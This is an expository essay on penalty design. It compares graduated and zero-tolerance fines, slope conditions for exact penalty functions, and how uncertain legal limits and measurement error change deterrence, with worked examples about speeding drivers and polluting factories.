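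No graduated fine that is nowhere larger can do the same. Such a fine would have to stay below 100 dollars at every speed under 75. Since it is continuous, it could not jump at 75, so it would be at most 100 dollars there. His gain from driving at 75 is exactly 100 dollars, so the fine would at best leave him indifferent between driving at that speed and obeying. Bannalia graphs a counterexample of the same form, then dismisses it as having "no real-life significance".

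That judgement is sound for fines, because the enforcer can avoid the problem by letting the new fine exceed the old one by up to a cent. If the margin rises from zero at the limit to one cent at 75, the graduated fine deters the driver at every speed, and it is larger than p only within about 0.3 miles per hour below 75.

The counterexample also depends on the 101-dollar fine applying at exactly 75. If it applied only above 75, the fine at 75 would be 100 dollars, the driver would be indifferent, and the original schedule would fail too. Under the theorem's other assumptions, the margin can shrink to zero in this way only where a higher fine begins exactly at a boundary and fines just below that boundary come arbitrarily close to the gain. An enforcer who wanted to be sure of deterrence would avoid such a schedule anyway, since it would fail if he had underestimated the driver's gain by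 even a dollar.

If an indifferent agent obeys, as Polinsky and Shavell assume in their models, the counterexample fails. A fine that equals the gain up to 75 and 100 dollars beyond it then keeps the driver at the limit, and it never exceeds p. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) justifies the assumption by arguing that a penalty slightly above the gain would make the agent obey. That justification fails here if the enforcer may never exceed p, because the fine at 75 already equals p, but it works if he may exceed p by a cent.

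### Gains with more than one peak

Assuming a single peak simplifies the proof, but the result holds without it. Suppose a driver who goes 63 miles per hour gets through the first of two traffic lights and gains 40 dollars. If he drives a little faster, he reaches the second light while it is still red, and his gain falls to 20 dollars at 67 miles per hour. If he drives faster still, he gets through both lights, and his gain rises to 100 dollars at 75 miles per hour, then only falls at higher speeds. Assume that the gain follows straight lines up to 75 miles per hour.

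A fine that followed this gain would fall as the driver's speed rose from 63 to 67, so he would pay less for going faster. Basing the fine on the gain's running maximum, m(x), avoids this. m(x) is the largest gain available from any violation up to size x, with staying at the limit counted as a gain of zero. For this driver, m rises to 40 dollars at 63 and stays there until 69, where his gain climbs back to 40. It then rises to 100 dollars at 75 and stays there.

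The new penalty is

s(x) = m(x) + d(x),

where d again rises continuously from zero and never exceeds ε. It can reach ε at any convenient violation size and stay there. This penalty never falls, because neither part does. It is continuous because the running maximum of a continuous function is continuous. It also exceeds the gain at every violation, since m(x) is at least g(x) and the margin is above zero.

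The penalty s still never exceeds p. For any violation size x and any violation y no larger than x, p(x) ≥ p(y) because p never falls, and p(y) ≥ g(y) + ε. So p(x) exceeds every gain available up to x by at least ε. Letting y approach the limit, where the gain is zero, shows that p(x) is also at least ε. Therefore p(x) ≥ m(x) + ε ≥ s(x).

This version covers a gain with any number of peaks, including none. It also covers an agent who loses from small violations and gains only from large ones. The penalty for such an agent can stay close to zero until the gain becomes positive.

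The assumption that the gain is continuous is harder to drop. If a driver got five dollars' worth of pleasure from breaking the speed limit by any amount, his gain would jump to five dollars as soon as he exceeded it. Every graduated fine would fail to deter him, because it would be less than five dollars for a small enough excess, though a flat fine of 106 dollars would still work.

### When a smaller penalty makes a difference

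In the theorem's setting, switching to the graduated fine doesn't change what anyone does or pays, because the driver obeys under both schedules. Real enforcers are in a different position. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, found that the best system never imposes a sanction if courts have perfect information, but added that real courts will impose some because they lack it.

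The objection that zero tolerance is too harsh on small offences thus depends on violations that the theorem rules out. Suppose the driver's speedometer reads one mile per hour too low, so he drives at 56 while believing he is at 55. This mistake costs him 101 dollars under the flat fine and 9.80 dollars under the graduated fine. The graduated fine has a real advantage here, but only if mistakes are added to the model, and mistakes also change how drivers respond to the two fines.

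### What the enforcer has to know

The enforcer can set a flat fine knowing only an upper bound on the largest gain, but he has to know the gain at every speed to tailor a graduated fine to the driver.

The difference matters when drivers vary. Suppose a second driver's gain is 20x − x², which also peaks at 100 dollars, but at a lower speed, 65 miles per hour. The flat fine of 101 dollars deters her too, but the graduated fine tailored to the first driver does not. Under that fine, she drives at about 62 miles per hour, gains 89 dollars, pays 56 and keeps 33.

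To deter both drivers, the enforcer has to base the fine at each speed on the larger of their gains. The fine then follows her curve at first, so it is a little over 19 dollars at 56 miles per hour instead of 9.80, and it exceeds 100 dollars from 65 onwards. Each additional type of driver can raise it further.

If the enforcer knows only that nobody gains more than 100 dollars, no graduated fine is sure to work. Any such fine is below 50 dollars for some small excess, and a driver could gain 60 dollars from that excess. The only schedules certain to deter everyone charge more than 100 dollars for any violation, however small, so zero tolerance is the right response when the enforcer doesn't know how the gain varies with the size of the violation.

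An enforcer who doesn't know any individual driver's curve may still know enough to set a cruder graduated fine. Suppose he knows that each mile per hour over the limit is worth less than 10 dollars to any driver, and that no driver gains more than 100 dollars in total. He can then charge 10 dollars for each mile per hour over the limit, up to a maximum of 101 dollars. This fine deters everyone and is never larger than the flat fine.

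The theorem also assumes that detection is certain. When it isn't, the theorem applies to the expected penalty, so the fine for a risk-neutral driver has to be s(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the chance of detection at speed x. If cameras catch one speeder in ten at every speed, the graduated fine is 98 dollars at 56 miles per hour and 1,010 dollars at 75 and above. If the chance of detection varies with speed, the enforcer also needs to know how it varies.

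The fine itself may then have to jump at the limit even though the expected penalty does not. Suppose the chance of detection rises in a straight line from zero at 55 to certainty at 75, so that q(x) = x/20. Over that range, the fine that produces the expected penalty s(x) is 201 − 5x dollars. It starts at about 201 dollars just above the limit, because the enforcer has to make up for rarely catching small violations, and falls to 101 dollars at 75.

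A fine set close to the offender's gain can also fail to deter if the court underestimates that gain. Polinsky and Shavell compared penalties based on the offender's gain with penalties based on the victim's harm. If a court values a $1,000 gain at $950 and fines the offender that amount, he still profits by $50, so he is not deterred, even if the act does $200,000 of harm. A penalty based on the harm would deter him even if the court badly underestimated the harm.

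They illustrated this with a million people whose gains and harms are spread evenly and independently between $1 and $100. The court penalises only those whose harm it judges to be greater than their gain, and people know in advance what errors it will make. If the court can misjudge both gain and harm by up to $1, social welfare falls by 32% under penalties based on gain, but by less than 1% under penalties based on harm. Even if it can misjudge harm by up to $25, welfare falls by only 4% under penalties based on harm.

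The gain-based penalty in the example has no safety margin, so the example overstates the danger for an enforcer who adds one. A graduated fine set 10% above the estimated gain at every speed will still deter a driver whose true gain is 9% higher than the estimate. But this margin protects only against errors proportional to the gain. If the estimate could be a dollar too low at any speed above the limit, every graduated fine could fail to deter some speeding, because the fine for exceeding the limit by a small enough amount is less than a dollar.

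## How steep a graduated penalty must be at the limit

A graduated fine has the least room for error just above the speed limit, where the fine and the driver's gain from speeding are both close to zero. Whether it deters him there depends on how fast each rises with speed.

### The slope condition

Let g′(0) be the rate at which the private gain rises at the limit. The driver's gain of 10x − x²/4 rises at 10 − x/2 dollars per mile per hour, so g′(0) is 10. Let p′(0) be the rate at which the fine rises at the limit. Since the gain and the fine both start from zero, his net gain from a very small violation is approximately

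(g′(0) − p′(0)) · x.

If the fine rises more slowly than the gain, this amount is positive, and he profits from speeding a little, however high the fine is at 75. A graduated penalty can therefore deter an agent only if

p′(0) ≥ g′(0).

The graduated fine from Bannalia's theorem starts at 10.05 dollars per mile per hour, just above this minimum.

If the two rates are equal, the outcome depends on how the fine and the gain curve. A fine of 10x deters the driver, because each additional mile per hour costs him 10 dollars and gains him slightly less. A fine of 10x − x²/2, which levels off at 50 dollars when x reaches 10, also starts at 10 dollars per mile per hour but then rises more slowly than his gain. He drives at 75 and is 50 dollars better off after paying the 50-dollar fine.

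A fine that at first rises faster than the gain may still stop only small violations. Suppose a woman is driving to catch a ferry on a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Each of the first 10 miles per hour over the limit is worth 2 dollars to her, each of the next 10 is worth 8 dollars because she might make the boat, and going faster than 75 brings her nothing more. If the fine is 3 dollars for each mile per hour over the limit, she loses money by driving at 60, where she gains 10 dollars and pays 15, but at 75 she gains 100 dollars and pays 60.

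A linear fine of kx deters an agent if k is greater than g(x)/x, the average gain per unit, for every violation size x. The ferry passenger's average gain peaks at 5 dollars when x is 75, so the rate must exceed 5. The first driver's average gain is 10 − x/4, which is always below 10. To set his rate, the enforcer needs to know only the initial slope of his gain, and this holds for any agent who values each additional unit no more than the one before.

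### Linear and quadratic fines

Under a linear fine of kx with k below 10, the driver speeds up until one more mile per hour is worth only k dollars to him. This happens at

x = 2(10 − k).

Under a quadratic fine of cx², his net gain is 10x − (0.25 + c)x², which is highest at

x = 5/(0.25 + c).

| Fine in dollars | Driver's speed | Fine paid | Net gain | Fine for driving at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
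| 9x | 57 | 18 | 1 | 180 |
| 10x | 55 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| x² | 59 | 16 | 20 | 400 |
| 10x² | 55.49 | 2.38 | 2.44 | 4,000 |
| Flat, 90 | 75 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Flat, 101 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 101 |

The quadratic fine never brings him down to 55, because its slope at the limit is zero for any c. The fine for a small enough excess is therefore always less than the excess is worth to him. With c = 10, he would owe 4,000 dollars at 75, but he still exceeds the limit by half a mile per hour.

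The 9x fine and the 90-dollar flat fine are both 10% too low, since a 10x fine or any flat fine above 100 dollars would deter the driver. Yet the 9x fine removes 90% of his excess speed, while the flat fine removes none. An enforcer who wants to slow drivers down, but is unsure how much they gain from speeding, therefore risks less by setting a graduated fine too low than by setting a flat fine too low.

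How much less depends on how quickly the gain levels off. The value of another mile per hour falls by 50 cents with each mile per hour the driver adds, so each dollar the rate falls short lets him go 2 miles per hour faster. If the value fell by only 5 cents, each dollar would let him go 20 miles per hour faster. If it didn't fall at all, a driver facing a fine of 9x would go as fast as his car could, and the graduated fine would fail as completely as the flat one.

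The linear fine also gets large at high speeds. It is 200 dollars at 75, almost twice the flat fine that deters the same driver, and 400 dollars at 95. This is a problem if the enforcer cannot collect that much or if people sometimes speed by mistake. Capping the fine at 101 dollars avoids these large fines and still deters this driver.

When detection is uncertain, the slope condition applies to the expected penalty. If the chance of detection starts from zero at the limit, no linear fine is steep enough. Suppose again that this chance is x/20 up to 75 miles per hour. A fine of 10x then gives a quadratic expected penalty of x²/2, and the driver exceeds the limit by 6.7 miles per hour. Raising the fine to 200 dollars for each mile per hour over the limit still leaves an excess of 0.49 miles per hour. Only a fine that jumps at the limit can keep him from exceeding it.

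### Exact penalty functions

Mathematicians face the same choice between linear and quadratic penalties when they solve optimisation problems with constraints, as do designers of AI systems when they train an agent to respect a constraint. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes how to replace a constraint with a penalty for violating it, which is multiplied by a weight and added to the quantity being minimised. The penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, the new problem has the same solution as the original one. The driver's linear fine is exact because he keeps to 55 once the rate reaches 10 dollars, but the quadratic fine is not, because no finite c keeps him there.

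The weight that makes a linear penalty exact depends on the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best attainable result improves as the constraint is relaxed. If the police raised the limit slightly above 55, the driver would gain 10 dollars for each mile per hour they added, so his multiplier is 10, the same as g′(0). Nocedal and Wright give the general theorem that, under standard conditions, a linear penalty is exact if its weight is greater than the largest multiplier.

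They illustrate the theorem with the problem of making x as small as possible while keeping it at 1 or above. Each unit below 1 improves the result by one unit, so the multiplier is 1. The penalised problem has its minimum at x = 1 if the weight is above 1, but has no minimum if the weight is below 1, because a smaller x is then always better. A driver for whom extra speed never loses its value is in the same position. The theorem covers only solutions near the limit, so it does not rule out a distant violation like the ferry passenger's.

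Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, extended the result to penalties that need not be linear. Their penalty is a weight α multiplied by a function Q of the violation. Q is zero at the limit and positive beyond it, and its initial slope Q′(0) is positive and finite. With a single constraint, the threshold for the weight is

multiplier / Q′(0).

For the driver, αQ′(0), the initial slope of the whole fine, must therefore reach 10. Han and Mangasarian generally require the weight α to exceed the threshold. If the problem is convex, which for the driver means that each additional unit of speed is worth no more than the last, a weight equal to the threshold is enough, as with the fine of 10x. They note that Q = x² does not qualify because its initial slope is zero, but that Q = x + x² does. The linear term deters small violations, and the squared term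 raises the fine for large ones.

Burke (1991) reports in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* that Eremin and Zangwill introduced exact penalties at about the same time in the 1960s. Burke also reports that in 1975 Bertsekas stated the condition for convex problems in terms of slope, requiring the penalty's initial slope to be at least the multiplier. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) calls the smallest weight that makes the penalty exact the "least exact penalty parameter".

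All these penalties have a kink at the limit, where the slope jumps from zero to a positive number. Without a kink, the slope at the limit would be zero, because the penalty is zero below the limit, and the penalty would not deter any agent for whom g′(0) is positive. A graduated penalty can therefore be continuous at the limit, but its slope must jump there to deter these agents.

The kink makes the minimum harder to compute, which is one reason quadratic penalties remain popular in numerical work. The usual method is to solve the problem repeatedly with increasing weights. For constraints that require a quantity to equal a given value, Nocedal and Wright prove that the weight times the remaining violation approaches the multiplier.

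Something similar happens with the driver. Under a fine of cx², he stops speeding up when the slope of the fine, 2cx, equals the value of another mile per hour. That slope is 8 dollars when c = 1, 9.76 when c = 10 and 9.98 when c = 100. Police who don't know his gain can observe how far he exceeds the limit under a quadratic fine and calculate the slope there, which is a lower bound on the rate that a linear fine needs.

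The driver's loss from driving more slowly gives an upper bound on the required rate. *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (Mangasarian, 1983) gives Zangwill's threshold for convex problems, which can be calculated from any point strictly within the limit. The threshold is the loss from moving to that point, plus one, divided by the point's distance from the limit. If the driver's formula also holds below 55, he loses 21 dollars by driving at 53, so the threshold is 22/2, or 11 dollars per mile per hour. Mangasarian proved that the multiplier is never larger than the same fraction without the added one, which is 10.50 here. The police could in principle learn the loss by asking how much they would have to pay him to drive at 53. From his answer and his behaviour under a fine of 10x², they could work out that the required rate lies between 9.76 and 10.50 dollars.

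An agent may also face several limits at once. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) uses the same weight for every constraint, and that weight has to exceed the largest of the constraints' multipliers. Suppose a lorry driver gains 10 dollars for each mile per hour over the speed limit and 30 dollars for each extra sack over the weight limit. A single rate per unit would have to exceed 30 dollars, three times what it takes to stop him speeding. Separate rates avoid penalizing speeding more than necessary, but the enforcer then has to estimate each gain.

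### Gains that are too steep for a linear penalty

The slope condition cannot hold for a linear penalty if the gain rises infinitely fast at the limit. Suppose the gain is √x dollars. The first hundredth of a mile per hour is worth 10 cents, or 10 dollars per mile per hour. The first ten-thousandth is worth one cent, or 100 dollars per mile per hour, and the rate goes on rising without bound for smaller violations. Under a fine of kx, the driver's net gain √x − kx is highest at

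x = 1/(4k²).

Under any linear fine, the driver therefore exceeds the limit, by 0.25 mph when k = 1 and by 0.0025 mph when k = 10. A graduated fine can still deter him completely if its initial slope is also infinite. For example, a fine of 2√x rises continuously from zero and is twice his gain at every speed above the limit.

Burke explains such cases with a condition called calmness. A problem is calm if, for some finite rate k, a small violation of size x never gains more than kx. Burke shows that a finite penalty weight can stop small violations exactly when the problem is calm. The problem of the driver with a gain of √x is not calm, because his average gain per unit, 1/√x, has no upper bound near the limit.

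Calmness usually fails only for exceptional positions of the limit, according to a result that Burke attributes to Clarke. If the police started charging at 55.01 instead of 55, the gain at that point would be rising by only 5 dollars per mile per hour, and a linear fine at that rate would stop the driver there. *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions* (Bertsekas and Koksal, 2000) lists conditions on the constraints under which a finite weight stops small violations whenever the gain has a finite, continuously changing slope. A single limit on a single quantity meets one of these conditions, so a finite weight fails here only because the slope of √x is infinite at the limit.

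Quadratic penalties also work less well against gains of this shape. To cut the original driver's violation to a tenth, the enforcer has to make c about ten times as large, but with a gain of √x, c has to be about 32 times as large. A similar example in *Complexity of first order inexact Lagrangian and penalty methods for conic convex* (2015) covers higher roots, for which the factor approaches 100.

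The steepness of the penalty at the limit matters where any violation at all is unacceptable. It matters little for a speed limit, since no camera could measure an excess of 0.0025 miles per hour.

A more serious problem arises when an agent gets a fixed gain from exceeding the limit by any amount. If a driver gets five dollars' worth of pleasure from going even slightly over 55, a fine that rises continuously from zero at 55 cannot deter him, because he can always exceed the limit by so little that the fine is less than five dollars. Making the fine steeper only reduces the size of his violation, even if the initial slope is infinite.

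### Starting the penalty before the limit

An enforcer can also start the penalty early, leaving a safety buffer between the point where the fine begins and the speed that drivers must not exceed. The legal limit then moves down to that point, and 55 becomes a target above it. Suppose the fine starts b miles per hour below 55 and equals (x + b)², with x still measured from 55. If the original driver's formula also holds at lower speeds, he chooses

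x = 4 − 0.8b.

Without a buffer, he drives at 59 miles per hour. With a buffer of 5, so that the fine starts at 50, he drives at exactly 55. He also pays 25 dollars on every trip, even though the enforcer considers 55 acceptable.

A steeper quadratic fine needs a smaller buffer. For a fine of c(x + b)², the buffer that brings the driver to 55 is 5/c miles per hour, and the fine he pays there is 25/c dollars. With c = 10, the police can start the fine at 54.5 and charge him $2.50 at 55. As before, the drawback is that anyone who drives much too fast owes thousands of dollars.

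A buffer doesn't make a linear fine effective if its rate is too low. If the police charge 9 dollars for each mile per hour above 50 instead of above 55, the driver still goes 57, because one more mile per hour still costs him 9 dollars. The buffer only raises his fine from 18 to 63 dollars.

The right buffer also differs between drivers. The second driver from the comparison of tailored fines, whose gain is 20x − x², drives at 57.5 when the fine of (x + b)² starts at 50. If her formula also holds below 55, the fine has to start at 45 to bring her down to 55. The first driver then goes only 51 and pays 36 dollars. A fine that starts low enough to keep drivers who gain a lot from speed at the limit therefore makes those who gain little drive slower than the law requires.

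A buffer can keep even a driver who enjoys breaking the limit below 55, but not at exactly 55. At 55, he could gain nearly five dollars by going slightly faster, while a continuous fine would barely increase, wherever it started. If the fine starts at 50 and rises by 11 dollars per mile per hour, he still drives just over 55. If it rises by 13 dollars, he stays at 50. A zero-tolerance fine of 6 dollars plus 10 dollars for each mile per hour over 55 also keeps him within the limit, but lets him drive 5 miles per hour faster.

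## When the agent does not know exactly where the limit lies

The driver can keep his speed at exactly 55 because he knows that the fine starts there. Many laws instead require "reasonable" care or forbid "restraint" of trade, and a court decides what those words mean only after people have acted. An agent then has to decide how far to go without knowing where the penalty begins, which changes how penalties that jump at the limit compare with penalties that rise from zero.

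### Sanctions and prices

Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) gives the best-known account of how a sudden jump in the penalty affects people who know where the limit lies. It defines a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden, and a price as a payment for doing something permitted. A sanction usually jumps at the limit, because anyone who goes even slightly past it faces the full penalty, whereas the payment under a price rises gradually as someone does more.

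Cooter argued that the jump makes people insensitive to the exact size of a sanction. Most sanctions are more than large enough to deter most people, so a moderate change in the penalty, or in how often the state imposes it, alters few decisions. People respond much more to a change in where the limit lies. For example, any flat fine above 100 dollars keeps the driver at 55, but he would drive at 60 if the police moved the limit there. He is sensitive to the size of the flat fine only around 100 dollars, where a cut from 101 to 99 dollars raises his speed to 75. A linear fine works like a price, because he slows down as the rate rises.

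Cooter also drew advice for officials from this, according to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of his article in the magazine *Regulation*. Officials should use a sanction if they know the best level of an activity but cannot measure the harm in each case, and charge a price if they can measure the harm but do not know the best level. Cooter classed negligence law, which penalises only careless injurers, as a sanction, and strict liability, which makes injurers pay however careful they were, as a price.

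### A limit that the court sets afterwards

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models an agent who has to act before the court sets the limit. Suppose a factory emits y tonnes of a pollutant a day. The owner earns B(y) dollars from the emissions, and the neighbours suffer L(y) dollars of harm. If the court sets the limit at z and y is above it, the size of the violation is x = y − z. The owner doesn't know z when he chooses y, but he knows how likely each possible limit is.

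Calfee and Craswell compared three penalty schedules:

- Under full damages, an owner above the limit pays for all the harm, L(y). This is a zero-tolerance penalty, because it jumps from zero to L(z) at the limit and then rises.
- Under incremental damages, he pays only for the harm beyond what a factory at the limit would have caused, L(y) − L(z). This is a graduated penalty.
- Under a constant fine, he pays the same amount K for any violation. This is a flat penalty.

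The best level for society, y\*, maximises the owner's benefit minus the harm. At that level, one more tonne benefits the owner as much as it harms the neighbours, so B′(y\*) = L′(y\*). If the court sets the limit at y\* and the owner knows it, he emits y\* under either kind of damages.

Now suppose he doesn't know the limit. Let F(y) be the probability that the court sets it below y, which is also the probability that he has to pay. Let f(y) be the rate at which this probability rises with y. Under full damages, his expected profit is

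B(y) − F(y)·L(y).

Differentiating this and using B′(y\*) = L′(y\*) gives the change in his profit from a slight increase in emissions above y\*:

[1 − F(y\*)]·L′(y\*) − f(y\*)·L(y\*).

He emits more than y\* (under-complies) if this is positive and less (over-complies) if it is negative.

The first term is an incentive to emit more, because an extra tonne does L′(y\*) of additional harm but the owner pays for it only if the court finds against him. Uncertain detection has the same effect in Becker's model. The second term is an incentive to emit less, because an extra tonne also makes the court more likely to find against him, and he would then owe damages for every tonne, not just the last. Becker's model has no such term because the offender faces the same probability of conviction however large his offence is.

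Incremental damages remove the second term. They are close to zero for a factory just over the limit, so the owner loses almost nothing by becoming slightly more likely to exceed it. His profit changes at the rate

[1 − F(y\*)]·L′(y\*),

which is never negative. He therefore never over-complies, and he under-complies whenever he has some chance of escaping liability at y\*.

Under a constant fine the corresponding rate is

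L′(y\*) − K·f(y\*),

which can be positive or negative depending on the size of the fine.

### How much the factory emits

Suppose the owner earns B(y) = 40y − y² dollars from emitting y tonnes, and the neighbours suffer L(y) = y² dollars of harm. The best level is 10 tonnes, where the owner earns 300 dollars and the neighbours suffer 100 dollars of harm. Without a penalty, he would emit 20 tonnes. Suppose also that the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range around 10 tonnes.

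| Range of the limit | Emissions, full damages | Chance of paying | Emissions, incremental damages | Chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10.0 | 0% | 10.0 | 0% |
| 8 to 12 | 8.8 | 19% | 11.2 | 79% |
| 5 to 15 | 10.0 | 50% | 11.9 | 69% |
| 0 to 20 | 11.0 | 55% | 12.4 | 62% |

At 10 tonnes, the owner has an even chance of escaping liability in all three uncertain cases, so under full damages his incentive to emit more is ½ × 20 = 10 dollars per tonne. His incentive to emit less depends on how concentrated the possible limits are. With the narrowest range, each extra tonne raises his chance of paying about 100 dollars by 25 percentage points, so his incentive to emit less is 25 dollars per tonne and he cuts his emissions. With the middle range, it is 10 dollars per tonne, which cancels his incentive to emit more. With the widest range, it is only 5 dollars per tonne, so he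 emits more than he should.

In each case the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell point out that their results contradict earlier writers who thought unbiased errors would not affect behaviour. They also show that risk aversion strengthens the tendency to over-comply under full damages.

Incremental damages fail here because they only just meet the slope condition even when the owner knows the limit. An extra tonne at 10 then earns him 20 dollars and adds 20 dollars to his damages. An even chance of escaping liability halves the expected damages for that tonne to 10 dollars, which is less than he earns from it.

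Uncertainty also weakens Cooter's claim about the size of a sanction. Doubling full damages doesn't change the emissions of an owner who knows that the limit is 10 tonnes. But doubling them cuts his emissions from 10 tonnes to 8.2 if the limit could be anywhere from 5 to 15, and from 11.0 to 8.7 if it could be anywhere from 0 to 20. The size of a sanction is unimportant only when people know roughly where the limit is and the sanction is already large enough.

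The owner has good reason to dislike the uncertainty. Under full damages, he expects to earn 259 dollars when the limit lies between 8 and 12 tonnes, compared with 300 when it is exactly 10. He would rather have a clear limit of 8.2 tonnes than an unclear one that averages 10. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* uses similar reasoning to explain why large companies accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Under incremental damages, the same uncertainty costs him only about 3 dollars, because he pays little for exceeding the limit slightly.

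### Correcting the incentives

If the court multiplies incremental damages by M, the owner's incentive at y\* becomes

[1 − M·F(y\*)]·L′(y\*).

This is zero when M = 1/F(y\*), the familiar rule of dividing the penalty by the probability of paying it. Since F(10) is ½ for all three ranges, doubling incremental damages brings the factory to 10 tonnes in each case. A graduated penalty that is too steep can also cause over-compliance. For example, tripling incremental damages cuts emissions to 9.5 tonnes when the limit lies between 8 and 12.

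The same multiplier is too large for full damages, which already give the owner an extra reason to stay low. Calfee and Craswell's formula for the right one is

M = L′(y\*) / [F(y\*)·L′(y\*) + f(y\*)·L(y\*)],

which comes to 0.57, 1 and 1.33 for the three ranges, from narrowest to widest. A court should therefore reduce full damages where the uncertainty is small. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, later confirmed that dividing harm by the average probability of punishment generally gives the wrong penalty. When a court applies one average multiplier to everybody, the best penalty is at most that amount. The best constant fine can be higher or lower.

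A court could also combine the two kinds of damages by charging a fixed sum D for any violation and adding incremental damages to it. The right sum is

D = L′(y\*)·[1 − F(y\*)] / f(y\*),

or 40, 100 and 200 dollars for the three ranges. The best jump therefore grows with the uncertainty. It shrinks to zero as the range closes in on 10, which fits the theorem from Bannalia, since a known limit needs no jump at all. The jump under full damages is about 100 dollars, so it is too large for the narrow range, right for the middle one and too small for the wide one.

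Calfee and Craswell also propose multiplying full damages by 1/F(y), using each factory's own probability of liability. The expected penalty is then L(y), as under strict liability, and the owner should choose the best level. Strangely, though, a factory that emits less can face a higher actual penalty. If the limit lies between 8 and 12, a factory that emits 9 tonnes pays 324 dollars when the court finds against it, while one that emits 12 pays 144, because it always has to pay. The rule also assumes that the owner has some chance of paying at any level he might prefer. In this case he has no chance of paying at 8 tonnes, so he emits 8 and keeps 256 dollars instead of emitting 10 and expecting to keep 200.

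Another of their rules also pays owners who stay below the limit. The owner pays L(y) − L(z) when this is positive and receives L(z) − L(y) when it is negative, so an owner whose factory emits 8 tonnes receives 36 dollars if the limit turns out to be 10. He then emits 10 tonnes whatever he believes about the limit, because each extra tonne always costs him as much as the harm it does. The drawback is that every factory owner has to go to court, including those who complied.

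Finally, the court can move the limit instead of the penalty. Suppose its decisions always fall within 2 tonnes of the limit it aims for. Under full damages, it should aim for 12, so that the possible limits run from 10 to 14 and the owner stops at the lowest. Under incremental damages, it should aim for 8, so that he is sure to be liable for any tonne above 10. If errors could be as large as 10 tonnes, incremental damages would require the court to aim for zero, and some of the limits it set would have to be negative. Calfee and Craswell accept that a complete correction may be impossible because of such natural bounds and because we do not know how judges and juries would respond.

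### Constant fines and distant violations

For a constant fine, Calfee and Craswell's formula is

K = L′(y\*) / f(y\*),

which gives 80, 200 and 400 dollars for the three ranges. The conventional formula, harm divided by the probability of paying, gives 200 dollars for all of them. They point out that the two agree in general only where people have just two options, such as committing a murder or not.

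With a fine of 80 dollars and a limit between 8 and 12 tonnes, an owner emitting 10 tonnes cannot gain by emitting slightly more or less. He expects to pay 40 dollars and keep 260. But if he ignores the rule and emits 20 tonnes, he earns 400 dollars, pays 80 and keeps 320. The formula fails because it uses only the slopes at 10 tonnes, so it can miss a profitable violation further away, as with the ferry passenger. No constant fine leads the owner to choose 10 tonnes in this example. Up to 144 dollars he emits 20 tonnes, and above that he cuts his emissions to 8, where he is certain not to pay.

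If the limit is between 5 and 15 tonnes, the fine of 200 dollars leaves him indifferent between emitting 10 tonnes and 20, since he expects to keep 200 dollars either way. A slightly higher fine makes him prefer to emit about 10. If the limit is between 0 and 20 tonnes, the fine of 400 dollars is enough to make him prefer 10 tonnes to 20. He expects to keep 100 dollars at 10 tonnes and nothing at 20.

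A constant fine works best here when the limit is very uncertain, because the expected fine then rises gradually over the whole range of emissions the owner might choose, much as a graduated fine would. When the limit is almost certain, the expected fine rises steeply over a few tonnes and then stays level, so once the owner has passed the highest possible limit, he has no reason to stop short of 20 tonnes.

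### Staying below every possible limit

These corrections aim for the socially best level, which leaves the owner liable about half the time in most cases. An enforcer who wants no violations at all has to keep his emissions at the bottom of the range, which is 8 tonnes if the limit lies between 8 and 12. Multiplying full damages by 1.5 is enough to do this, but no multiple of incremental damages is. Even if the court multiplies incremental damages by ten, the owner emits 8.5 tonnes and has a 13% chance of violating the limit.

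The reason is the same as for linear and quadratic fines. Just above 8 tonnes, the chance of liability rises in proportion to the excess. If the penalty jumps at the limit, the expected penalty therefore rises linearly, which can deter the owner if the rise is steep enough. If the penalty rises linearly from zero, the expected penalty is roughly quadratic and never stops the smallest violations.

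Uncertainty about the limit therefore favours a jump in the penalty if the aim is complete deterrence. This is a serious qualification to the theorem that a graduated penalty can replace a zero-tolerance one. The owner's gain is ordinary and smooth, and the replacement fails only because he does not know exactly where the limit lies. But the jump also keeps him at 8 tonnes even when the court would have allowed 12.

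### Measurement error

An enforcer can announce an exact limit and still measure conduct inaccurately. Calfee and Craswell note that the economist Peter Diamond modelled this case in 1974, and that going a little further affects the chance of liability just as it does when the limit itself is uncertain.

Suppose the limit is 55 miles per hour and everyone knows it, but the police radar reads up to 2 miles per hour too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. The police fine any driver whose reading is above 55. The chance of a fine is zero at 53, a quarter at 54, a half at 55 and certain at 57 and above. A flat fine of 101 dollars therefore produces an expected fine that rises by about 25 dollars per mile per hour between 53 and 57. The error turns the jump in the expected fine at 55 into a slope that starts below the limit, so drivers who obey the law may have to pay.

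This is enough to stop the fine from deterring the driver from the earlier sections, because he can no longer obey the limit for free. At 55 he expects to pay 50.50 dollars, and if his formula holds at lower speeds, slowing to 53 to be safe costs him 21 dollars. At 75 he gains 100 dollars and pays 101, so he loses only a dollar and chooses that speed. The flat fine has to exceed 121 dollars to deter him, and he then drives at 53, two miles per hour below the limit.

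A linear fine of 10 dollars for each mile per hour of measured excess also fails, but by less. It kept him at 55 when the radar was accurate, but with the error he drives at about 56.7. To bring him back to 55, the police have to double the rate to 20 dollars, because the radar shows a driver at 55 as over the limit only half the time. He then pays an average of 10 dollars a trip even though he never exceeds the limit.

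The police can fix the flat fine without raising it from 101 dollars by ignoring readings up to 57. Nobody driving at 55 or below then pays anything, and each mile per hour above 55 adds about 25 dollars to the expected fine, which keeps the driver at exactly 55. The same tolerance makes the linear fine of 10 dollars worse, because the expected fine then rises too slowly just above 55, and he speeds up to about 58.3. But the tolerance works only if the police know the largest error their radar can make. If the radar sometimes reads 10 miles per hour too high, a few law-abiding drivers will still pay.

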